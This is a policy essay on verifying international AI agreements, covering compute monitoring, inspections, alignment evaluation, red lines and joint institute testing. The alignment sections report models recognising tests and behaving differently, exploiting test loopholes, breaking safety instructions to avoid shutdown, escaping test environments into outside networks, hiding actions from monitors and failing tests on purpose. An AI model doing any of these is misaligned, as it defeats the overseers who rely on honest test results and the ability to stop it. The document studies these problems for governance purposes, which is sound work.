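A developer that trains below the limit could submit a log showing how many chips it used, for how long, and on which model and data. Because the developer could invent the log, Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. Inspectors could later check these snapshots against the declared run.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that operators could fit quickly to existing data centres. Devices called network taps record traffic between the machines. Inspectors then pick parts of the declared work and have them rerun. If the declaration is accurate, the new results should match the recorded ones.

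Repeating a small sample of a run takes fairly little compute. Rechecking one-thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation run would take about 2,900 chip-days, or 32 chips for 90 days. The repeated results may not match the original exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different last digits. Engineers would therefore have to agree on how large a difference to accept, since too much tolerance would allow a false log to pass.

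To repeat the work, somebody needs the model and some of its training data, which companies want to keep from their rivals. In Cankaya's system, each side supplies computers that it trusts, both repeat the calculation, and they compare the results under strict controls on what information can leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, similarly proposes combining special-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run calculations without revealing the underlying data. Ideally, the inspectors would learn only whether the declaration was true.

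According to the Oxford report of July 2025, such a system was possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by a writer who says he is no expert, judged on 1 December 2026 that governments still could not deploy the tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published in the newsletter amodo, describes a test site where researchers have fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. These tests are more informative than a demonstration by the inventors, but a few racks in a research cluster are very different from a secretive company's data centre with 100,000 chips.

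IFP, an American think tank, recommends more test sites, prizes for new methods, one fully verifiable data centre and research programmes at two government agencies. The data centre seems especially useful, because many of the difficulties will appear only when all the parts have to work together.

### Inspections

Inspectors can use simpler methods sooner, such as counting chips, looking for signs of tampering, installing cameras and comparing a building's electricity use with the reported computing work. Governments know how to do this kind of inspection from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, although inspectors would need new training to recognise an altered server.

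The invented clause at the start of this reference allowed two visits a year, which would be far too few, because a site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, between one visit and the next. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first, and reducing the number of inspections once tamper-resistant mechanisms could replace them. They also propose staff interviews, protection for whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which inspectors demand at short notice when they suspect a violation.

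A permanent inspector sees who comes and goes, how the machines are connected and which customers get priority. Even knowing how busy a military data centre is during a crisis could help an enemy. Exempting military sites would protect these secrets, but it would also let any state move a forbidden training run to an army base.

According to the Oxford report, detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons are politically very difficult to verify. A limit on training compute would avoid much of this difficulty. Inspectors would not have to examine every weapon that uses AI, because the chips in a single drone could not train a frontier model.

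### Responding to a breach

An unexplained gap in a log would probably lead first to questions, then to a challenge inspection. If the accused state refused the inspection, or inspectors found a forbidden run, the other states could stop supplying it with chips. Scher and colleagues also list sanctions and visa bans.

Article XII of their draft recognises a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations, as a last resort, against facilities that are developing superintelligence. The threat of such operations might deter a small country. It is least believable against the United States and China, the two states that matter most, because both governments know that a strike by one on the other's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

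A government that accuses another of cheating also has to show evidence. It may be able to publish a satellite image easily, but not a report from an agent inside a company. Neutral inspectors help because they can confirm a suspicion without the accuser revealing its source.

Inspectors also need to detect a training run before it finishes, because a finished model fits on a portable drive. If they discover the run in its second month, they can stop it, but if they discover it a year later, they may be able to shut the building without being able to locate the weights.

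### Hidden sites and better training methods

A state could try to evade verification by building an undeclared data centre. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticises plans to deter dangerous projects by threatening sabotage, and argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than some strategists assume. The same difficulty applies to a treaty, because a state can't respond to a project it hasn't noticed.

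Supporters can reply that a secret run needs chips, electricity and skilled people, all of which leave traces. The table suggests that this reply is good for 10²⁶, where a cheating state would have to hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, fairly good for 10²⁵, and weak for 10²⁴. But a single hidden run of 10²⁴ would probably produce a model no stronger than ones anybody can already download. The low threshold is partly a safety margin, so that a state would have to cheat on a much larger scale to gain anything dangerous.

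Distributed training reduces this margin. A developer can connect several smaller sites over the internet, which slows training but makes each site less conspicuous. In principle, about 20 clusters of 16 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and about 2,000 could perform 10²⁶. Slower connections increase the number of chips or the time needed. Inspectors would have to watch for common ownership, bulk purchases and heavy traffic between sites, and add up all the compute used in one run. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training advanced significantly.

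Better training methods are a deeper problem because a state can benefit from them without cheating. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to look for ever smaller clusters.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well. They would enforce the restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which may work for a company laboratory with 500 employees, but it is hard to see how inspectors could establish that nobody anywhere was thinking about a forbidden idea. A government could also use its power over research to target scientists it dislikes, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarianism. If progress in methods stays fast, a compute limit provides some time,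 but how much depends on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

### Secrets, mistrust and the number of inspections

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would help because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections.

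The article argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, because better analysis of power use or network traffic makes cheating easier to detect but can also let inspectors infer more about legitimate secrets. States may then restrict the data, which leaves some doubt, and domestic opponents of the agreement may use that doubt to demand more inspections.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues more optimistically that new tools could make agreements credible without states or companies exposing their secrets. Both views can be partly right, because a method that gives only a yes or no answer reveals less than a visit, but each government has to trust that the equipment has no hidden function. Each will want to take the equipment apart first, and its rival may object that doing so teaches a government how to fool the equipment.

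States that don't trust each other can still reach an agreement, because verification is designed for that situation. Whether they do depends on what each thinks it could gain by cheating. A simple game with invented scores shows why. Each of two states either restrains its AI development or races, and the table gives the first state's score.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
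| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

In this scenario, mutual restraint is the best result, and a state races only because it fears the other will. It should restrain itself if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections can give it that confidence.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner expects a lasting advantage, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and trusting the other to comply only makes cheating more tempting. Inspections can still help if they catch cheating early enough for the other state to join the race, which lowers the cheater's score to 2. With these scores, cheating is worse on average than complying if the chance of detection is above one-third.

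RAND's model is much more elaborate. States first choose how much oversight to impose at home, then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As states come to believe that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across cognitive tasks) is near, less time remains to punish a cheater. In the simple game, the cheater's score would stay at 5 even after detection. RAND therefore recommends agreeing on penalties that would still matter after artificial general intelligence arrives. Fear of a catastrophe also deters some cheating, because the cheater would suffer too.

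Whether restraint is rational for both states depends on what they believe they would gain by getting ahead in AI. The article in War on the Rocks argues that advance warning of large training runs is a more realistic bargain than a cap, because both sides could keep developing AI. But it acknowledges that a leader who expected a decisive advantage would have little reason to take part.

### Whether a great power would agree

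Neither the United States nor China currently wants a compute limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, judged in July that mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for now. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel the two countries announced in September have no verification or enforcement.

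Carnegie suggests that each country reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. RAND's results imply that a country that registers its chips and audits its data centres would also create the records that a later agreement would need. Smaller countries could add some pressure by making access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits, a proposal summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This could influence companies that want to sell models abroad, but it would not affect a government training one in secret.

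The American public may be less opposed than the US government. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll from early October in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The poll question did not cover whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in the United States.

A serious accident could change both governments' positions faster than engineers can develop verification equipment. David (in Somerville) expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean switching off data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, because nobody could yet verify what running chips were doing. Working equipment would let data centres run for permitted uses during a pause, making it much cheaper and therefore easier to accept.

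## Alignment and human control: agreed wording, shared research and joint testing

Inspectors might one day use chip registers and network taps to confirm that a country had kept to a compute limit, but they still couldn't tell whether the models trained within it do what people want. Governments have included alignment or human control in several declarations since 2023. However, they have not agreed on how to measure either, and scientists have not yet given them a measure to adopt.

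### Why a clean test result proves little

Researchers who assess a model's alignment may be looking for different things, whereas engineers who add up the FLOP in the same training log should get nearly the same total. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". It adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour and that other researchers use different definitions. Behaviour is a practical focus because evaluators can observe it, but a test may not distinguish a model that always obeys from one that obeys only when observed.

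Evaluators also see only a sample of what a model does. Suppose they give an agent 1,000 tasks, order it to stop partway through each one, and find that it stops every time. If the agent really ignores a fraction *p* of such orders, the chance of this perfect record is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

That chance is still about 5% when *p* is 0.003. By the usual 95% standard, the evaluators therefore can't rule out that the agent ignores three stop orders in a thousand, which would be 3,000 if users gave it a million. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*.

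The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, and they often don't. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much about other settings from a test. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, then to several agents working together.

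Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, is a more awkward problem. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of real tasks, but recognises four tests out of five and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of trials. The chance that they see none in 1,000 trials would rise from about 1 in 23,000 to about 1 in 7.

This has already spoiled real evaluations. Bengio and colleagues report that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Evaluators can remove clues that reveal a test, but they can't be sure they have found them all. Inspectors who count chips don't have this problem, because observing a chip doesn't reduce the power it draws.

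### What two scientific panels found about control

The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular scientific report on general-purpose AI. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, while more than 100 independent experts decided its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The experts found that some models can distinguish evaluations from real use and behave differently in each (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Some models also exploit loopholes in tests, so a developer could release a model without noticing that it has a dangerous ability.

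The experts were more reassuring about loss of control itself. They judged that current systems lack the abilities to pose a full loss-of-control risk but are improving in relevant areas, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This judgement dates from February 2026, before AI agents broke into real networks that summer. The break-ins don't necessarily contradict it, because an agent can escape from a test without being able to resist being shut down, but they do make it less reassuring.

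The United Nations Scientific Panel was more pessimistic in July. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory experiments, systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers usually design such experiments to provoke this behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it would in an office. The Panel also concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

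The Panel's most important finding for treaty drafters is about human oversight. UN texts and the Council of Europe's convention rely on that phrase, but according to the Panel nobody has yet turned it into a measurable requirement that specifies when a person must step in and whether they can reverse what the system did. Adding a person doesn't automatically help, since someone who has to approve 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. The Panel would assign people to the decisions that involve the most uncertainty or ethical judgement, and to tasks whose results no program can check.

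Even a willing and attentive overseer may have the wrong information. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Panel compares this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. It sees some promise in examining models' internal calculations, for example by training a small program to detect signs of dishonesty in them. But to do that with a closed model, outsiders would need much deeper access from the developer than most now have.

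The two panels' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other. He also sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. But the UN Panel's 40 members, who include Americans, Chinese and Russians, expressed broad agreement with the findings. Although no member had to endorse every point, this is more agreement than their governments have reached on the subject.

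### A shared research agenda and a fund

Scientists have agreed on what research is needed, though not on a standard. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It divided research into assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. A second meeting, in May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

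The 2026 edition added a fourth area, preparing society for failures, because the year's incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. On control, Bengio and colleagues want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They also want ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems. If one model is used to judge another's behavior, somebody has to know whether its judgments are reliable, and the people in charge may no longer be able to follow the whole arrangement.

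Their list also includes defining "clear, operationalizable red lines", meaning behaviours or abilities that no AI system should be allowed to have. By making this a research task, the contributors in effect concede that the scientific literature does not yet offer suitable red lines that governments could adopt as they are.

The Consensus has no budget or deadlines and does not assign the work to anyone. It also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

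The largest international fund for alignment research is the Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists partners that include Canadian and Australian government bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities, but no Chinese organisations. In its first round, the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It also offers researchers computing power. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million and says the projects came from eight countries.

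The average grant is therefore about £450,000, enough for a small team for a couple of years. The whole round cost about a third as much as Denmark's Gefion supercomputer. OpenAI provided a fifth of the money, which also gives it an interest in research on systems like its own, although it shares the decision with many other funders. The first grants date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results. At the time, the government planned a second round, but applications are now closed and UK AISI thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Alignment research often takes years, so it will be harder to attract people from better-paid work on making models more capable if the fund cannot promise a second round.

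### Red lines that scientists have proposed

The most specific proposals came from an early meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. At later meetings, they discussed how to enforce these limits. In Venice in September 2024 they called for research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to set red lines that others could verify.

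The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, had wider support but less detail. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. The Call gave examples, such as self-replication, but left the choice of lines to governments.

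With less than a month to go, no such agreement exists. The closest texts are the September statement that Finland and Norway led and the Paris Call, and neither sets a specific red line. Maria Ressa, the journalist who presented the Call for Red Lines at the General Assembly, and Bengio, who signed it, now co-chair the UN Panel, but the Panel is not allowed to recommend limits.

Letting governments choose the "red lines" made it easier to collect signatures, but it may also explain why so little followed. People worried about surveillance and people worried about runaway AI can both support "red lines" while expecting quite different rules.

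### The institutes' network and its joint tests

Governments do most of their practical cooperation on testing through a network of public institutes, which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members changed its mandate and name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain has become its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

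UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name. Its new name describes its work fairly, because its members have always spent more time on how to measure models than on which results would be unacceptable. The American member has also just been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* mentions.

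The members have run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, in November 2024, on Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked to answer from a given document. The main lesson was that the results could change with small differences in method or with the way a team had optimised its copy of the model. For example, an institute that stores each parameter in fewer bits to save memory is testing a slightly different model from the others.

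The second test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The teams gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

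Safeguards varied between languages and between kinds of harm. The UN Panel has since reported the same pattern more generally, finding that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Passing a safety test in English is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave safely in Nairobi or Hyderabad.

The teams also had trouble agreeing on what counted as a pass. They used a second AI model to judge the answers, then had people review them, and the model and the reviewers sometimes disagreed. For example, if a model replies in Telugu that it can't help with a burglary but then explains how to open the lock, the automated judge may record a pass because of the refusal, while a human reviewer records a failure. The teams concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for both the AI and human judges.

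The institutes turned to agents in their third test, whose results came out in July 2025. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The teams took tasks from public benchmarks and focused more on how to run such tests than on which model scored best.

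That was sensible, because an agent's score depends heavily on the rules of the test. If an agent succeeds at a break-in 20% of the time, an institute that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 20%, while one that allows ten attempts and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Both figures are correct, so a treaty that set a limit of 50% would also need to specify the number of attempts.

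UK AISI names participants from the same nine members as in the second test, which do not include the United States, but Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* lists ten participating countries. If American experts did not take part, the test went ahead without the member where the most frontier developers are based.

None of the three tests examined whether a model resists shutdown or behaves differently when it appears to be unmonitored. The network has so far worked on the skills it would need for such a test. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice guidance, which covers choosing a benchmark, keeping results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping proper logs. Its next guidance should focus particularly on agents.

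Members are still debating some basic questions. Singapore's institute has written about how to test a whole system, including its tools and users, and France's institute has written about what to test first when time and money are short. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they work, except where details would help someone build a weapon or let developers train a model on the answers.

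The Canadian exception could cause trouble between rivals. FedScoop reports that Scale AI built a chemistry test with the American institute and keeps its 600 questions private because models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, doing well on those questions without having the general ability. But Beijing would have no reason to accept a failing grade on secret American questions. Both sides could publish the method and a few sample tasks, and then each write half of the secret ones. They would still have to agree that the two halves were equally hard.

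### Which research can rivals share?

Ten friendly institutes can share quite a lot. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask what two rivals, the United States and China, could safely share. They identify four dangers of joint work: it might make the most capable models everywhere more dangerous, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

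They then assess four areas of work against these dangers. They judge research on verification and shared protocols (written procedures and definitions) to be easier than evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as software and computing clusters. The table shows their approach applied to one task from an easier area and one from a harder area.

| Danger | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Jointly testing how well models attack networks |
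|---|---|---|
| More dangerous models everywhere | Very low, because the parties write down what they already know | Low at first, but a hard test gives developers a target |
| A rival catches up | Very low | Considerable, because methods that bring out a model's best performance also improve it in use |
| Secrets leak | Low for the definition, higher for later reports | High, because realistic tasks reveal which attacks and weaknesses each side knows about |
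| A rival does harm | Low, though a state may push wording that suits its own companies | High if the testers get access to unreleased models |

The entry on catching up has a precedent. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers then built the instruction into products. A government that shared its best testing techniques would risk giving away similar ways to improve a model's answers.

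The analysis by Bucknall and colleagues fits these two cases well, but it deliberately covers the dangers of cooperation and not the benefits. Cooperation may be easiest in some areas partly because it produces little that is new there. An agreed definition of an incident, for example, would not help anyone find out whether a model is under control.

Their favourable view of verification also needs some qualification. Researchers reveal little by designing a method together, especially if they publish the code and pay people to find flaws in it. But as Bucknall and colleagues recognise, using the method again raises the problem of what inspectors might learn.

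Tests of obedience seem to fall between the two columns. Whether a model stops when told to is not a military secret, and the test tasks can be as ordinary as sorting invoices. Bucknall and colleagues similarly argue that rivals could share tests for biased or false content without revealing anything sensitive. But sharing work on obedience could still help a rival. Training on people's ratings began partly as a way to make models follow instructions and also made them far more useful, and better methods of control could do the same.

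Governments have accepted that kind of danger before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, because it was safer if both sides had them. Scientists also already cooperate more than their governments do. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017.

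### Turning a ban on self-replication into a measurable commitment

The Beijing participants wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Copying is the simpler of the two and a good test of how far a red line is from being a rule.

Researchers have disagreed about whether models have crossed it. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. A few months later Britain's institute published its own replication tests, called RepliBench, and concluded that leading models could complete many of the steps but did not yet pose a credible threat. Most of the disagreement was about what counts as replication. The models at Fudan already had their own weights on the machine and only had to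 start a second copy. The British tests also included stealing weights from a protected server, passing an identity check to rent a computer, and keeping the copy running. Newer models are far more capable than those in either study.

A definition of prohibited copying has to exclude routine cloud operations, where software starts extra copies of a model when demand rises, without a person approving each one. It also has to cover a criminal who tells an open-weight model to spread from one computer to the next, which the Beijing wording arguably allows because the criminal has given explicit human approval. A rule based on the consent of the receiving computer's owner would solve both problems, since the cloud company has agreed to the extra copies in advance and the criminal's victims have not.

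The negotiators would then have to choose between banning the ability to self-copy and banning the behaviour. Ability is easier to test, since evaluators can tell the model to copy itself in a sealed network and see whether it succeeds. The model might fail on purpose, but several attempts with different prompts make that less likely. However, an agent that can set up a server and install software on it has most of the skills it needs to install itself, so a strict ban on the ability would also ban useful products. A ban on the behaviour targets the real danger, which is a model that copies itself when nobody asked it to. But evaluation awareness undermines tests of behaviour the most, because a model that can tell it is being tested may refrain from copying itself.

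A workable clause would probably use the behaviour as the limit and the ability as a warning:

> An AI system replicates without permission if it starts a working copy of itself, or of a model with similar abilities, on a computer whose owner has not agreed to this. Each Party will have its developers' models tested before release in 3,000 trials that give them an opportunity to replicate but do not instruct them to. A model that replicates without permission in any trial may not be released. If a model replicates when instructed to in any of 100 further trials, it may be released only with safeguards that both Parties have approved.

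All the numbers are invented, but negotiators could discuss what they imply. If the model does not recognise the test, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000. If each trial were as long as a task in the 1,000-task test described earlier, 16 H200 chips could run them all in about three days. Writing 3,000 convincing situations would take much longer. They would have to look like ordinary work, with realistic passwords left where the model could find them, and the evaluators would need to write new situations once a developer had seen the old ones.

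The clause still doesn't provide for checking the first Party's results. If the model is open-weight, the other Party can download the weights and repeat the trials, but only after release. If it is closed, the other Party's experts would have to visit the developer and run a few hundred trials that they chose themselves. If they ran 300 and saw no replication, they could rule out only replication rates above 1%, and would still be relying on the first Party's results for lower rates.

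The visitors would also need to know that the model they tested is the one that customers get. The developer could give them a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file of weights. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. But developers update their models often, so the Parties would have to decide how much further training requires a new test. Retesting after every small update might never end, while never retesting would let a developer have a harmless version tested and then train it into a different one.

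The clause also applies only before release. But a model can replicate as soon as its developer lets it use a computer, and it is closest to its own weights while it is inside the company. The Parties would do better to require the test before the model first gets access to the internet. They would then have to detect unreleased models, and a fingerprint can't help with that.

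## What is left to national programmes, and why

Foreign experts who tested an unreleased model inside a developer's offices would have more access than most governments have to models trained in their own countries. Still, nearly every rule that a company could be punished for breaking is national or, in the EU's case, regional. Some would gain a lot from being international, and others very little.

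### Which issues need other countries

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, examined nine policy areas across data, compute and models. They judged each by four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- **Cross-border externalities.** One country's AI harms people in another.
- **Regulatory arbitrage.** Companies move to wherever the rules are weakest.
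- **Uneven governance capacity.** Some governments lack the staff or equipment to do the job themselves.
- **Interoperability.** Incompatible national rules split markets or make safety measures less effective.

All four factors apply to model evaluations. A badly tested model can do damage abroad, its developer can choose a country that requires no tests, most governments can't run the tests themselves, and 30 different national tests would waste time. The factors apply less strongly to bias. A biased hiring tool mostly harms applicants in the country where employers use it, and those employers can't easily move. Countries also protect different groups, such as castes in India, so a common rule would have to be vague.

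The table sets the study's results beside what governments had done by early December 2026.

| Policy area | Benefit of acting internationally | What governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Strong | No agreement; the United States licenses some remote access by itself |
| Content provenance (where a text or image came from) | Strong | Separate labelling rules in the EU and China |
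| Model evaluations | Strong | Voluntary joint tests; common framework promised in the Paris Call |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | US–China channel announced; separate reporting duties in the EU and California |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | Voluntary codes; binding duties in the EU for the largest models |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | Council of Europe treaty from 1981; national and EU laws |
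| Data provenance | Lower or mixed | EU and some American state rules on disclosing training data |
| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | American export controls and deals with Gulf states |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | National discrimination laws; a duty in the Council of Europe's AI convention |

Governments have not followed the study's priorities. In the five areas with strong benefits, they cooperate only voluntarily, if at all, while treaties cover privacy and discrimination, where the benefits are weaker. Those treaties grew out of human rights law, so negotiators could build on decades of court decisions, whereas nobody had regulated frontier models before.

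Whether chips can be left to national programmes depends on what a government is trying to achieve. National programmes and trade can work quite well for countries that only want a fair supply of chips, but international control would be essential for those that want to cap training runs, because they need to know where everybody's chips are.

The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the study's partner organisations, recommends national rules or a lighter form of international governance for the four weaker areas. Whether to govern the stronger areas internationally also remains open, because the four factors cover only the reasons for acting together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names the same four problems and lists the costs of solving them jointly: less national sovereignty, less experimentation with different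 rules, and long negotiations between countries that want different things.

Uniform international rules have the drawback of preventing countries from experimenting with different approaches. A treaty signed in 2023 might well have fixed one compute threshold for everyone before anybody had seen how quickly such thresholds go out of date.

United Nations University is more worried about arbitrage. It warns of a race to the bottom as companies exploit the gaps between international frameworks, national rules and industry standards that develop separately. How serious this is depends on how legislators write the rule. A developer can't escape the EU AI Act by moving its laboratory, because the Act applies to anyone who offers a model in Europe. But a country that regulated only the training runs on its own territory could lose them to its neighbours.

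### What the agreements exclude

The UN's Dialogue and Scientific Panel cover only non-military AI, so diplomats discuss military AI elsewhere. One such forum is an expert group on autonomous weapons, which has met in Geneva since 2017 and decides by consensus. Excluding military AI probably made it easier for military powers to accept the two new bodies. It also means that the Dialogue can discuss whether an AI agent follows instructions when a hospital uses it, but not when a military uses the same agent.

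Governments can separate military from civilian uses of a model fairly easily, but its weights and the data centre that runs it may serve both. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) gives the example of Gulf data centres that were struck in June 2026 on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations. Banks, payments and transport failed in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. An inspector whose mandate covered only civilian AI would have had trouble deciding which machines in those buildings to count.

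The Council of Europe's convention has three exclusions, all in Article 3, and they differ in strength:

1. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
2. For activities that protect its national security, a state is "not required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that it still respects international human rights law and its own democratic institutions. The state itself makes the first judgement about what counts as national security.
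3. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The third exclusion matters most for frontier developers, and the incidents of summer 2026 show where it might stop applying. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's models escaped from isolated test environments and got into outside systems, and Anthropic later reported similar cases. If an escaped agent read patients' records on a hospital's network, the test would have interfered with the patients' privacy, so the convention should apply to it. But a government would usually learn of the interference only after the escape, and because of the exclusion it has no general duty under the convention to supervise such tests beforehand.

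These gaps also appear outside international texts. The EU's AI Act excludes military and national security uses, along with research and testing before a model goes on the market.

### Who may examine a model in training

Suppose a company's engineers notice, halfway through a large training run, that the model has been hiding some of its actions from its monitoring software. Whether any public official can find out and act depends heavily on where the company is and where it plans to sell the model.

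The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can ask for access through the interface that customers use or by deeper technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules.

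These are the strongest formal powers of the three, but they depend on a model being meant for sale in Europe. The duty to notify means officials should at least know about any such model above the compute threshold. A company that trained a model only for its own researchers could argue that the Commission has no right to see it.

**The United States.** President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers at length:

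1. Each company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
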